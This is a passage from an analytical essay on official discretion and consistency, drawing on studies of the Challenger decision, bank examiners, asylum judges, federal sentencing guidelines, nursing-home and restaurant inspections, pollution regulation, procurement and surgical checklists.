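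The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they investigated it as their procedures required. They concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that a second ring would back it up if the first failed, so they classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the engineers openly reported the damage and their reasoning in formal reviews before flights.

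Suppose reviewers accept any damage up to 25% worse than the worst they have accepted before. After four steps they could be accepting about 2.4 times the original damage (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4), although they never approved a large increase in any single review. Two organisations could start with the same rule and the same caution, and end up with very different limits because one of them happened to have a series of small problems.

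Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought the engineers' reasoning was wrong from the start. NASA had argued that because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure, there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers never meant the beam to crack, so the crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

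Vaughan had begun with the more familiar theory that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind when NASA's documents showed that several apparent violations had followed the agency's procedures. For example, managers had repeatedly waived a formal restriction on launches, but the rules allowed such waivers.

The rival reading rests mainly on the night before the launch. The forecast was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their evidence, pointing out that gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. In a private discussion, one of Thiokol's managers then told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers overruled the engineers and recommended launching. The commission concluded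 that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. NASA had postponed this launch several times and hoped to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. An engineer testified that the managers had wanted proof that flying was unsafe, when they normally demanded proof that it was safe.

Vaughan does not deny that there was pressure. She argues that it had worked mostly by shaping what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, and that the managers that night were applying their usual demand for solid data, which the engineers' charts did not meet. Her account explains the years before 1986 well, since the engineers had gone along with flying despite the damage, but it is weaker on the final night, when engineers and managers who had lived through the same history split, with those who answered for the schedule and the contract on one side. Pressure seems to explain that split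 better.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 did not settle the argument. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and the investigators found that NASA had come to treat such strikes as a maintenance problem after many flights had survived them. They also found that managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station.

The two readings suggest different remedies. If the main problem is pressure, an organisation should protect people who object and give them the power to stop a launch. That would help much less with normalisation, because few people inside would still see anything to object to. In that case, an organisation would do better to write down in advance how much damage should stop a flight, and to have outsiders decide whether that limit can be changed.

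## The same case before different officials

The fourteen pulp mills differed in their equipment, neighbours and permits as well as their managers, so it is hard to tell how much the managers mattered. Comparisons between officials have the same problem, because officials may handle different mixes of cases. Some American banks even choose their supervisor. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved to a different federal agency in 2007 after its old supervisors had become critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. If risky banks seek out a lenient supervisor, that supervisor may give worse ratings than a strict one.

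Researchers can get round this when something unrelated to the case decides who handles it. Suppose that a high rating is a bad one, and that

rating = problems at the bank + severity of the supervisor + error.

If two supervisors take turns examining banks on a timetable fixed in advance, the banks will on average have the same problems whichever supervisor visits. Errors also average out over thousands of visits, so the difference between the supervisors' average ratings is the difference in their severity. Random assignment, mentioned earlier for judges, allows the same comparison.

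### Two supervisors for one bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used such a timetable to compare state and federal bank supervisors in the United States. A bank with a state charter answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape, the two agencies began taking turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones.

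Both sides use the same rating system, CAMELS, named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of these and overall. The overall score affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

The main comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' 2013 version covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Only banks whose latest rating was 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, so the results apply to banks that had recently looked healthy. On average, the same bank's rating was 0.095 points worse when a federal agency led the examination. This difference is equivalent to federal examiners rating roughly one bank in ten a full point worse, and is about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own rating over time.

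| Banks that state supervisors shared with | Downgrades | Federal share | Upgrades | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve | 655 | 73% | 317 | 35% |
| The FDIC | 5,291 | 60% | 2,634 | 46% |
| Either agency | 5,946 | 62% | 2,951 | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues summarise this as federal supervisors downgrading banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. By these counts, the ratio was about 1.6 overall, 2.7 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 for the FDIC. The ratio was 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signal real concern.

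The gap appeared in all six components. It was widest for management (0.119 points), where examiners have the most room for judgment, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

Banks also reported different figures after a federal examination. Their non-performing loans rose by about 3% relative to the average, their capital ratios rose slightly and their return on assets fell. Loan growth did not measurably change. The most likely explanation is that federal examiners made banks acknowledge more bad loans, since an examination presumably does not make borrowers less reliable. Some of these changes began in the six months before a federal examination. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiner, the true difference in severity is larger than the measured one.

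### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) criticised an early draft in a letter to the researchers, complaining that the draft opened with the failure of Washington Mutual, which state supervisors had never regulated. The complaint was fair, but the estimates don't depend on that example.

CSBS also argued that a bank's condition can change between two visits. But because of the timetable, a bank is about as likely to deteriorate before a state visit as before a federal one. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, made a similar argument in Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, saying that chance changes should not keep going in the same direction for 15 years.

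The supervisors' main complaint was that the researchers had misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal examiners share their findings, often visit banks together, and normally agree on the rating in a joint examination. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told Rehm that the alternation was really a matter of who signed the report and whose letterhead it carried. But if only the signature and letterhead changed, the ratings should be similar. Cooperation would normally narrow the gap, unless the agencies tended to leave bad news for the federal report, and CSBS did not suggest that they did. The results also held when the researchers excluded the larger FDIC banks, where joint examinations are the norm.

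CSBS's letter identified two real weaknesses in the draft. The draft had said that ratings don't change between examinations, but supervisors often changed them during the financial crisis. The later version says only that they rarely change. CSBS also noticed that in the draft, the FDIC both upgraded and downgraded banks more often than the states did, which would suggest that the FDIC was readier to change ratings in general, not simply stricter. In the 2013 version, the FDIC made slightly fewer upgrades than the states. Because the difference in upgrades reversed between versions, it deserves less trust than the difference in downgrades, which stayed large in both.

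### Whether the milder supervisors were wrong

CSBS argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. It said state examiners know the local economy and can often get a problem fixed without a downgrade. The comparison based on the timetable can't show which rating is correct, because it measures only how much the two supervisors' ratings differ.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Banks in states with a wide gap had repaid less of their bailout money by 2012. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to become "problem banks" later. The researchers take this as a sign that mild ratings delayed corrective action.

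This evidence is suggestive at best. A "problem bank" is one with a rating of 4 or 5, so the supervisors' own ratings define the outcome. Failures are a more independent measure, but their link with the gap disappeared once the researchers included the problem-bank rate and two other measures in the same calculation, perhaps because failures and problem banks overlap so much. Nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random either, so a local slump could both make supervisors lenient and cause banks to fail. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't read these patterns as cause and effect, and that the best rate of problem banks is probably above zero, since banks have to take some risks.

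### Why state supervisors were milder

The researchers tested three explanations by checking where and when the gap widened. The first was concern for the local economy. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. State supervisors seem to have been more lenient with banks when a closure would have most hurt local jobs and lending.

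The evidence on resources was weaker. States that spent a larger share of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings somewhat closer to those of the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference.

The early draft had also suggested capture, because state departments are partly funded by fees from the banks they supervise. CSBS called this insulting, and Seru conceded to Rehm that the evidence was not conclusive. The published article finds no support for capture. States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient, and states whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were stricter. The researchers interpret those job moves as a sign that the examiners were able, though banks may also like to hire people with a reputation for toughness. State supervisors were especially lenient with large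 banks, but this fits all three explanations, since large banks pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand.

### Asylum

In asylum cases, a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture or death. An applicant in the United States must show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. Officials decide whether the applicant's story is true and, if so, whether it meets that standard. Asylum officers interview people who apply on their own initiative, and immigration judges hear most of the claims that officers don't grant. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges.

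Within each office or court, staff assign nearly all cases without regard to their merits. The researchers also focused on countries whose nationals often win asylum, and compared judges who had decided at least fifty cases from the same country.

| Court and applicants | Court's average grant rate | Strictest judge | Most lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% |
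| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% |

Luck can't explain a spread this wide. If every Miami judge had the same 30% chance of granting each claim, their grant rates over 50 cases would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and few would fall outside 17% to 43%. But half of the judges granted fewer than 15% or more than 45% of claims.

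Some asylum offices were much more consistent than others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted an officer as an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office's average. By this test, 2% of officers were outliers in the most consistent region and 51% in the least. The test exaggerates the contrast, because the first region granted 62% of claims and the second 26%, so an outlier's grant rate had to be 31 percentage points from the average in the first but only 13 in the second. But the share of outliers also differed greatly between two regions with nearly equal grant rates. It was 6% in the region that granted 35% of claims and 35% in the region that granted 38%. All the offices belonged to one agency with a common training course, and supervisors reviewed every decision.

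Differences between courts are harder to interpret, because applicants usually apply near where they live. TRAC, a research project that publishes data on immigration courts, points out that a judge in one city may see fewer valid claims than a judge in another. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tried to account for such differences when it analysed decisions from 1994 to 2007. After it adjusted for nine factors, including nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer, applicants in San Francisco who had first applied on their own initiative were still 12 times more likely to win than those in Atlanta. GAO couldn't adjust for how convincing each applicant's story was, because the records don't show that.

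Judges in the same court still grant asylum at very different rates. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over roughly six years, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

Since then the courts have become far stricter. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges refused 94% of claims in June 2026. The Trump administration had dismissed many judges and appointed others, and 279 left in two years, equal to 38% of the earlier bench. But most judges who stayed also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points. This is not a clean experiment, because policies changed over those years and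 the mix of cases may have too, but it suggests that a judge's leniency depends partly on circumstances.

Two judges who refuse nearly every claim will agree on nearly all of them, even if they have quite different ideas of who deserves asylum. If each grants 6% of the same claims, they can disagree on at most 12%. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky feared, in a reply to *Refugee Roulette*, that politicians would respond to inconsistency by firing the judges they regarded as outliers, which would make the remaining judges less independent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had themselves warned that an outlier may be the one who is deciding fairly.

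### Disability benefits

Taylor observed in another reply, *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, that similar disparities had long been familiar in other agencies. Disability insurance is a well-known example, and researchers have been able to track how those decisions later affected people.

US Social Security pays disability insurance to people it finds unable to work. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) asked how many recipients would have worked without it. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would overstate the answer, because recipients tend to be in worse health. But applicants who shared some observable characteristics reached examiners at random, and some examiners approved more claims than others.

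Suppose that two examiners each get 1,000 similar applicants. The strict one approves 600 and the lenient one 700. Later, 300 of the strict examiner's applicants have jobs and 272 of the lenient one's. The only difference between the groups is that 100 more people in the second received benefits, so the effect of benefits on those people's employment is

(272 − 300) / (700 − 600) = −28%.

This assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would, which doesn't always hold for real officials. The Canadian refugee judges described earlier disagreed on 13% of cases even though their approval rates were equal.

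Maestas and colleagues estimated that the outcome depended on the examiner for 23% of applicants. Without benefits, these applicants' employment rate would have been 28 percentage points higher. The effect ranged from zero for those with the most severe impairments to 50 points for the least severe.

When a strict examiner refuses 100 marginal applicants, about 28 more of them work than if they had been granted the benefit. Most of the others lose the benefit without gaining a job. Whether strict or lenient examiners are right depends on how bad it is to pay someone who could work compared with refusing someone who couldn't, which employment records don't measure.

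### Wording, incentives or culture

State and federal examiners used the same rating scale, and asylum judges in one courthouse applied the same definition of a refugee. The wording of the scale and the definition left room for different decisions, but it can't explain why some officials were stricter than others.

The remaining explanations are hard to separate. When state supervisors went easier on banks during a slump, they may have been responding to pressure from local politicians. They may equally have worked in departments where people had come to believe that a struggling bank deserves time. Either would widen the gap between state and federal examiners when unemployment rose. Similarly, the asylum offices where officers agreed most may have had a stronger shared understanding of the law, or supervisors who checked decisions more carefully.

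To tell such causes apart, researchers need one thing to change while the rest stays the same. An agency can send two officials to the same case and have them discuss it, as one American county did with its food inspectors, or a government can tighten the rule and keep the same officials.

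## Whether narrowing discretion gives more even and better results

US federal judges once had wide freedom over sentences. In one comparison from 1974, one judge gave a defendant three years where another would have given twenty. Marvin Frankel, himself a federal judge, called this unchecked power "terrifying and intolerable". In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which bound judges from the late 1980s until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Researchers can therefore compare federal courts before the guidelines, while they were binding, and after they became advisory.

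### Sentencing before and after the guidelines

Under the guidelines, a judge works out a range of months from the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. While the guidelines were binding, the judge normally had to choose a sentence within that range.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites two estimates of how much the binding guidelines reduced differences between judges. In the first, which covers 25 cities, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. Measured in months, the difference fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. In the second, the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later. Most of the variation had other causes even before the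 reform, though being assigned a harsh judge could still matter to an individual defendant.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges still had to consult the guidelines but could depart from the range. In December 2007, *Gall* made it harder for appeal courts to overturn such departures, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

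Yang linked 636,063 sentences from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who imposed them. To make sure that judges in the same courthouse faced similar cases, Yang kept only the 163 courthouses where defendants' age, sex, race and other characteristics were unrelated to which judge they got, which left 270,334 cases. The figures below compare a judge one standard deviation from the courthouse average with an average judge.

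| Period | Constraint on judges | Sentence length, all cases (months) | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum charged (months) | Rate of going below the range on the judge's own initiative (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Binding guidelines, deferential appeals | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 2003–2005 | Binding guidelines, strict appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2005–2007 | Advisory guidelines | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
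| 2007–2009 | Advisory guidelines, very deferential appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

The last column fits the view that rules and checks make judgment uniform. Judges' rates of sentencing below the range differed least when the guidelines were binding and appeal courts were strict, and most when both constraints were weak.

Yang concludes that *Booker* alone did not cause the increase in differences between judges and that weaker review on appeal was also needed. Departure rates support this conclusion better than sentence lengths do. Differences in sentence length between judges doubled over the decade, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, during the strictest period. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much in that period as they did at the end of the decade. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the early rise in those cases, because the 95% confidence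 intervals for the first two periods don't overlap. They do overlap for all cases together, so the early rise there is less certain. *Booker* also applied to every judge at once, so Yang had no comparison group that stayed under binding guidelines.

Judges appointed after *Booker* were about 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to go below the range without a request from the prosecution. Yang found that they also differed from judges George W. Bush had appointed before the decision, so the fact that he appointed many of them does not fully explain the gap. Judges who had worked under binding guidelines seem to have kept some of the habit of following them. An optional rule may therefore keep decisions fairly uniform for a while, then lose influence as people who never had to follow it replace those who did.

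### Prosecutors and mandatory minimums

Prosecutors also affect sentences. Congress has set mandatory minimum sentences for some crimes, and these still bind judges after *Booker*. But a minimum normally applies only if the prosecutor brings a charge that carries it.

Suppose a lenient judge would give a drug dealer 40 months and a harsh judge would give 70. If the prosecutor adds a charge with a minimum of 60 months, the lenient judge has to give 60 and the harsh judge still gives 70, so the gap between the judges shrinks from 30 months to 10. But if a prosecutor in the next office doesn't add the charge, the lenient judge will give one dealer 60 months and another 40. Someone who compared only the judges would think the minimum had made sentencing more even.

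If prosecutors ignored who the judge was, judges who are randomly assigned cases would all see mandatory minimums in about the same share of them. Yang found that the shares differed between judges, and that the standard deviation of the shares rose from 2.3 percentage points in 2000–2003 to 3.5 after December 2007. Prosecutors can replace the original charges after they learn who the judge is. Patrick Fitzgerald, then the chief federal prosecutor in Chicago, told the sentencing commission that prosecutors were much less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when they expected a sentence far below the guideline range. In the published version of the study, Yang (2014) concludes that prosecutors appear to choose charges that carry mandatory minimums partly in response to the judge.

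Prosecutors' offices also follow different practices. In 2011 the commission reported that in some districts more than 75% of eligible drug defendants received a particular enhanced minimum sentence, while in others none did.

Yang also infers that prosecutors play a large role, since differences between judges fall by nearly half when cases with mandatory minimums are left out. This is weaker evidence, because those cases carry longer sentences, so the same percentage disagreement produces a bigger gap in months. Yang's data start in 2000, so they can't show how much power moved to prosecutors when the guidelines first became binding. But they do suggest that prosecutors used mandatory minimums more selectively once judges had more freedom. A strict rule for judges can leave plenty of discretion in the system if someone else decides when the rule applies.

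It is harder to say whether binding guidelines made sentences better. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the old binding one. Judges have experience of both, but they also have an interest in their own discretion. Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) found that black defendants received sentences two months longer than white defendants after *Booker*, partly because of prosecutors' charges. Baron-Evans and Stith's *Booker Rules* (2012) argued instead that freer judges had improved racial fairness, and other researchers Yang cites found no significant change in racial gaps in sentence length. So the evidence that binding guidelines made sentences more even between judges is stronger than the evidence that they made sentences better.

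### Thirty-one standards or a thousand rules

Nursing-home regulators in the United States tried to make inspections consistent by repeatedly splitting broad standards into narrower, more detailed requirements. Homes complained that broad standards were unfair, consumer groups thought them unenforceable, and lawmakers suspected inspectors of using them as an excuse to do nothing. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors.

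Australia introduced only 31 standards in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, had expected inspectors to apply such vague standards inconsistently. They tested this at about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria by sending an experienced nurse to inspect each home at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards until both had rated the home.

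The nurse and the team agreed 88% of the time on whether a home was homelike, and 94% after comparing notes. Their total ratings across all 31 standards had a correlation of 0.93. In Tennessee, by contrast, two teams of inspectors visited 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only 25% of the breaches that the first had. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal inspectors found 437 breaches between them, but only 8% were cited by both.

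These percentages measure different things. Suppose one American team cites 20 of 500 requirements, another cites 40, and 5 of these are the same. The second team has confirmed only 25% of the first team's citations. But the two teams agree on the 445 requirements that neither cited, so by the Australian measure they agree on 450 out of 500, or 90%.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite considered whether easy agreement about satisfactory homes had inflated their figures. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, and the nurses and teams agreed about failures as often as about passes, so the Australian result would probably hold under a stricter measure. The size of the gap between the countries is much less certain, because the samples were small and the timing differed. When American teams visited 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, as the Australians had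 done, both teams cited 58% of the breaches that either cited.

#### How detailed rules might produce inconsistency

Braithwaite and Braithwaite based their explanation on watching 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones. Nobody can check a thousand requirements in one visit, so American inspectors remembered some and forgot others. One said they used about 10% of them repeatedly. What a team found also depended on who was in it, and a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy problems. Inspectors often decided first that something was wrong and then searched for a requirement to cite, so two teams could notice the same problem and record it differently.

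One inspection team found food problems too serious to investigate in the time available. It marked every dietary requirement as met and sent a dietician two weeks later, who found that many had not been met. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a paradox of discretion, because each extra rule gives inspectors another option. Reiss had made a similar objection to Davis's programme of using rules to confine discretion.

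Australian inspection teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one and had to give the home their reasons. They also asked residents for their views. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food, even if they never agree on what counts as nice food. Detailed rules were easier to satisfy on paper. When American inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, some homes wheeled in residents who were asleep.

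Some evidence from within the United States supports this explanation. Researchers in Wisconsin had five two-person teams rate nine homes on just 11 criteria, and the teams' ratings were fairly consistent, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Ho's study of restaurant inspections, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), also concludes that simpler criteria would probably make inspectors more consistent. However, consistency can mislead, because inspectors who give everyone the top grade will rarely disagree. Ho recommends San Diego's simpler scoring sheet as a model, but also reports that nearly all restaurants there got an A.

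The Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because they missed the same things. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which Australian inspectors failed to uncover. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that the Australian inspectors may have been consistent in finding the problems that "shallow digging" could reveal.

The comparison doesn't show that vague wording is better than precise wording, because the Australian system also had fewer requirements, more discussion and a different way of gathering evidence, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. A list of 31 precise rules might have worked just as well. The researchers suspected from their fieldwork that there was serious inconsistency between Australian states, but they didn't test this. Discussion and training may have given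 inspectors within each state their own common understanding of the standards, much as baseball's two leagues each had their own strike zone.

### Sending two inspectors to the same restaurant

Food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, tried more discussion without changing the health code. They inspect 11,000 establishments, according to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial in which a randomly chosen half of the inspectors took part in peer review and the rest worked as usual.

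According to Stanford Law School, each participant spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, and each scored the violations separately before they discussed where they differed. Managers used the results to find the parts of the code that caused the most confusion, and covered them in weekly training sessions.

The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when looking at the same kitchens. An inspection covers many items, so they could disagree this often even if they read the code in similar ways. If two inspectors had a 98% chance of agreeing on each of 50 items, independently of the others, they would differ on at least one item in about 64% of visits (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). But a single item can be enough to change a restaurant's score.

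Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups did alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19%. It also appeared to reduce differences between inspectors, and the county made it standard practice.

The random assignment makes it likely that peer review caused the increase in recorded violations, but it can't show that all the extra violations were correctly recorded. Inspectors who know that a colleague will see their scores may become stricter for fear of looking careless. The evidence that inspectors' scoring became more alike is also less certain than the evidence that they recorded more violations. The programme also took up a fifth of each participant's working week.

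The inspectors King County paired all came from one department. Closing a steady gap between two departments, like the one between state and federal bank supervisors, would probably require pairing inspectors from one with inspectors from the other.

More consistent inspections can widen some differences in results. In work on restaurant grading, Ho shows how to correct for stricter inspectors in some areas, but also finds that a more accurate system can magnify differences between cuisines. If those differences reflect real hygiene problems, the new grades are better, but some restaurant owners will still see them as less fair.

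### Choosing which factories to visit

Inspectors have discretion over where to look as well as how to judge what they find. Until 1990, American nursing-home inspectors had to choose a random sample of residents to examine. When they met a neglected resident outside the sample, some quietly added that person to it, while others followed the procedure and ignored what might have been the home's worst problem. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the value of this kind of discretion.

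The state's pollution regulator was supposed to inspect factories at a minimum frequency but often did not. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where to make them. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that promotes field trials.

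Under the reform, plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But these plants complied only slightly more, and the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues thought the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants. To check this, they used records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator to model how the regulator chose its targets. They estimate that half of the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

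They also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted. Its choices could still be valuable, because even poor guesses can help when a few plants cause most of the pollution. Suppose that one plant in ten is very dirty, and that an inspection cuts pollution by 10 tons at a dirty plant and by 1 ton at any other. Inspecting plants at random then cuts pollution by an average of 1.9 tons per inspection. An inspector who picks a dirty plant half the time cuts it by an average of 5.5 tons, nearly three times as much.

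The trial itself shows that adding many random inspections achieved little. The threefold difference is less certain, because it comes from simulations that depend on the model being roughly right. Extra inspections might also have achieved less whichever plants received them, since the regulator was already visiting the plants it suspected most.

Random visits are still useful, because inspectors who can choose freely may avoid a friend's factory and won't learn much about plants they never visit. Random samples also give a fairer comparison between two offices, because neither office chose its cases. For restaurants, Ho recommends checking a few easily measured items at random, such as the temperature of three foods. This measures hygiene well but is a poor way to investigate signs of a specific problem, such as a bad smell from the cellar.

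### Who approves the purchase

While inspectors in Gujarat lost some control over their work, researchers gave public procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, more. These officers buy supplies for government offices, and separate monitors check that they have followed the rules before approving a purchase. The checks are meant to prevent officers from overpaying or taking bribes.

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran a field experiment with 600 officers in 26 districts. They shifted authority from monitors to some officers and, for comparison, introduced performance pay. Greater autonomy by itself reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. Performance pay had little effect overall.

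Both results depended on the monitor. Autonomy saved more money where monitors tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year, and performance pay helped only where monitors did not cause delays. Bandiera and colleagues also found that officers with more autonomy spent longer on procurement, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been slow. Bonuses failed under slow monitors probably because an officer can't bargain well with a seller who expects months of delay whatever the officer does.

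Suppose an item should cost 100 rupees and an officer left alone would overpay by 5. A monitor prevents 4 of those 5 rupees of waste, but a slow monitor's delays lead sellers to charge an extra 13. The item costs 105 with no monitor, 101 with a prompt one and 114 with a slow one. Giving the officer autonomy would therefore save 9 rupees where the monitor is slow and lose 4 where the monitor is prompt, even though both monitors enforce the same rules.

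Davis proposes checking discretion by having a second person review it. But Bandiera and colleagues point out that monitors are also employees with their own aims, so the best division of authority depends on whether the officers' aims or the monitors' are closer to the organisation's.

The experiment is better evidence about officers already in the job than about a permanent reform. VoxDev's *Autonomy* acknowledges that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to procurement, though it might also improve the quality of the monitors. It recommends combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase, which can still catch an officer who overpays but can't delay the order.

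Bandiera and colleagues measured prices and quality, not whether officers made more similar decisions. But if slow monitors had been pushing up prices in their own districts, giving officers more discretion would have made prices more even across districts by removing the delays.

### When precision helps

A precise rule is most likely to make decisions more consistent when officials can easily observe the relevant facts and have time to check every requirement, and when other people can't easily work around the choice it governs. A rule that requires cold food to stay below a stated temperature meets these conditions fairly well, because two inspectors with working thermometers should get nearly the same reading. When officials already have many requirements to check, adding another may take attention away from the rest, so Kaplow's calculation of when a rule is worth its cost should include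 the rules already in force.

Making a rule more precise tends to move discretion elsewhere when one person applies the rule but another decides whether it is used. Prosecutors can decide this through the charges they bring, and nursing-home inspectors decided it themselves when they chose which requirement to cite. Before tightening such a rule, a government would need to examine every stage leading to the final decision. If it measured only the stage it had tightened, it could easily mistake a transfer of discretion for a reduction.

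Rules that narrow discretion can stop officials from using what they know. Gujarat's inspectors had a rough idea of which plants were dirty, but assigning inspections at random made no use of it. Letting officials act on such knowledge helps only if they use it for the organisation's purposes, so the case for discretion is weaker where bribery or favouritism is common.

Organisations can combine fixed rules with discretion. A UK government report notes that few researchers have systematically compared regulation by goals with regulation by detailed rules, and that most real systems use both. A pollution regulator could guarantee every plant an occasional random visit and let inspectors choose where to make the rest. The random visits would help show whether the inspectors were choosing well.

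## Whether a rule that worked in one organisation works when copied

Governments and companies often adopt a rule because it worked somewhere else. A copy should work about as well as the original if the written procedure produces the benefit, but it may achieve little if the benefit depends on the unwritten understandings of the people who first used the rule. Hospitals provide some of the best tests, because many have adopted the same procedures and keep records of patient outcomes.

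### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for operations. Surgical teams go through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm who the patient is, check whether the patient has had antibiotics and introduce themselves by name.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, Toronto, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They recorded the results of 3,733 operations, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded 3,955 more. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

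The study had no comparison group. Haynes and colleagues argued that nothing else was likely to change results so much in less than a year, and the improvement remained significant whichever hospital they left out. But it isn't clear how the checklist produced the improvement. The researchers tracked six safety steps. One hospital took all six for 94% of patients both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the researchers didn't measure, might explain this, or staff might have taken more care because they knew they were being studied.

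Another hospital did not complete all six steps for any patient in either period, yet its complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of its patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A hospital that already gave antibiotics on time could not have gained much from better timing.

### Mandatory adoption in Ontario

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues describe asking each hospital when it had adopted a checklist and comparing the three months before adoption with the three months after. The original report, *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (2014), counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery.

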